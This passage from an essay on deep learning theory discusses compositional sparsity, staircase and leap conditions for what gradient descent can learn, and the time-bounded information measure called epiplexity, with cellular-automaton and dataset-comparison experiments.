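One proposed pattern is compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. For example, one can sum 20 numbers by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, so that no step handles more than two numbers. Poggio and co-authors argue in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) that this property explains why deep networks can represent functions of many variables.

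By the standard guarantee, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any function of $d$ variables with bounded slope to accuracy $\epsilon$ using on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ units. If the function is a tree of two-variable functions, a deep network with the same tree structure needs only about $d\epsilon^{-2}$. With 20 variables and an accuracy of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is $10^{20}$ units for the shallow network and 2,000 for the deep one.

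But compositional sparsity excludes very few rules that a computer can apply. A circuit of two-input gates can compute any efficiently computable function, and such a circuit is compositionally sparse. Parity of ten bits, for example, takes nine gates, and the pseudorandom generator also has an efficient circuit. The property concerns what a network can represent with few units, and showing that gradient descent will find the representation requires further assumptions. Nor can one tell from a dataset which composition produced its labels.

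Parity is hard to learn because there is no sign of progress until all nine of its gates are right. Targets with a staircase structure provide intermediate signals. Any function of inputs equal to +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz, 2022) requires that the products in the target's sum can be ordered so that each contains at most one input that has not appeared before. For targets that depend on a few of the inputs, the paper proves that this condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for a type of two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to the total number of inputs.

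*SGD learning on neural networks* generalises this condition with a measure called the "leap". Parity of ten bits has a leap of 10, while majority vote has a leap of 1 because each input appears as its own term in the sum, with a weight of about 0.18.

Staircase structure, which takes the labels into account, comes closest to predicting what is hard for gradient descent to learn. Yet it also misclassifies noise when applied literally to a finite table. If the labels of all 20-bit inputs are random, the weight of each product is typically about 1/1,000 in size and almost never exactly zero. All the single inputs therefore appear in the sum, and the leap is 1. The theorems avoid this problem by keeping the target fixed while the number of irrelevant inputs grows. A practical version would need to ignore products whose weights fall below some minimum size.

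The expansion into products is informative when the inputs are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and a single pixel means little on its own. Researchers would first have to find the right coordinates for images, which may be the hardest part of what a network learns.

### What a learner with limited time can extract

Kolmogorov complexity treats pseudorandom labels as simple because it allows the shortest program unlimited running time and does not ask how anyone could find it. Finzi and colleagues limit the running time. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$ and assign probabilities to the labels $Y$ given the inputs $X$, they choose the one that minimises

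$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(Y|X)}\right]$$

The epiplexity of the labels is the length $|P|$ of the best program in bits, and it measures their learnable structure. The remaining term is their time-bounded entropy, the number of bits needed to encode the labels with that program's help. It measures whatever looks random to a learner working within the time limit.

An experiment with cellular automata shows that programs of the same length can produce data with different epiplexity. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are on or off. At each step, a fixed rule determines every cell's new state from its old state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits specify any one of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps from a random starting row. Under rule 15, the models soon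 predicted almost perfectly and had little left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the outcome looked random. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of noise and rich structure, the loss fell slowly throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any learner limited to polynomial time. The theorem treats the seed as random. For one fixed table of labels, however, the shortest fast program can contain the 128-bit seed, and the labels would then count as structure.

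The gap between the definition and what gradient descent can learn is larger for parity. A fast program that contains the list of ten bits predicts every label, so the formal epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is zero, much as for majority vote. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could restrict the programs to models that a given optimiser can reach with a given architecture. This would separate parity from majority vote, but only by making the definition depend on what networks can learn.

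The same issue affects measurement. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to make their estimates. Their quickest estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss, which is the regret from prequential coding. This area is near zero if the loss never falls, as with rule 30, and large if the loss falls slowly over a long time. If a network failed to learn parity, parity would therefore get the same score as noise. Their more rigorous estimate, based on requential coding, also requires training runs.

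With these methods, they compared web text, chess games and CIFAR-5M, a large set of small artificial images, using the same amount of computation for each. Text had the highest epiplexity and the images the lowest. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as exact pixel values. The result also depended on what the model had to predict. For the same chess games, putting the final board before the moves gave higher epiplexity than putting the moves first, at least with enough computation.

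With more computation, a model can learn a simpler function from the same dataset, and the change can be abrupt. For rule 54, models with little computation learned approximate laws for the moving patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain budget, models that could work through the steps one at a time became the better choice, probably because they applied the short underlying rule directly. Estimated epiplexity then dropped.

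Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity mainly to help choose training data, and *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) estimates it during training for this purpose. However, Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) trained small transformers on two artificial datasets. In one, sequences had rich background patterns but only 10% contained a useful clue to the label. In the other, the background was simpler and 95% contained the clue. A score for total learned structure always favoured the first dataset, but in two of three runs, models trained on the second made better predictions after the background changed. The score depended almost entirely on validation loss, so the experiment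 tested a cruder measure than epiplexity.

Epiplexity complicates the idea that structured data keeps networks simple. The more structure a dataset has by this measure, the longer the program a learner needs, so highly structured data should lead to more complex functions than data with a trivial pattern. A model trained on text with high epiplexity can still be simple relative to the amount of data, because the text's random content is larger than its structure by orders of magnitude.

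Random labels have almost no epiplexity, because the best short program gives every label the same probability. But a network trained until it fits those labels exactly memorises them, so the function it learns is far more complex than their epiplexity would suggest. To predict that complexity, one would also need to know the labels' time-bounded entropy and how much of it training forces the network to store.
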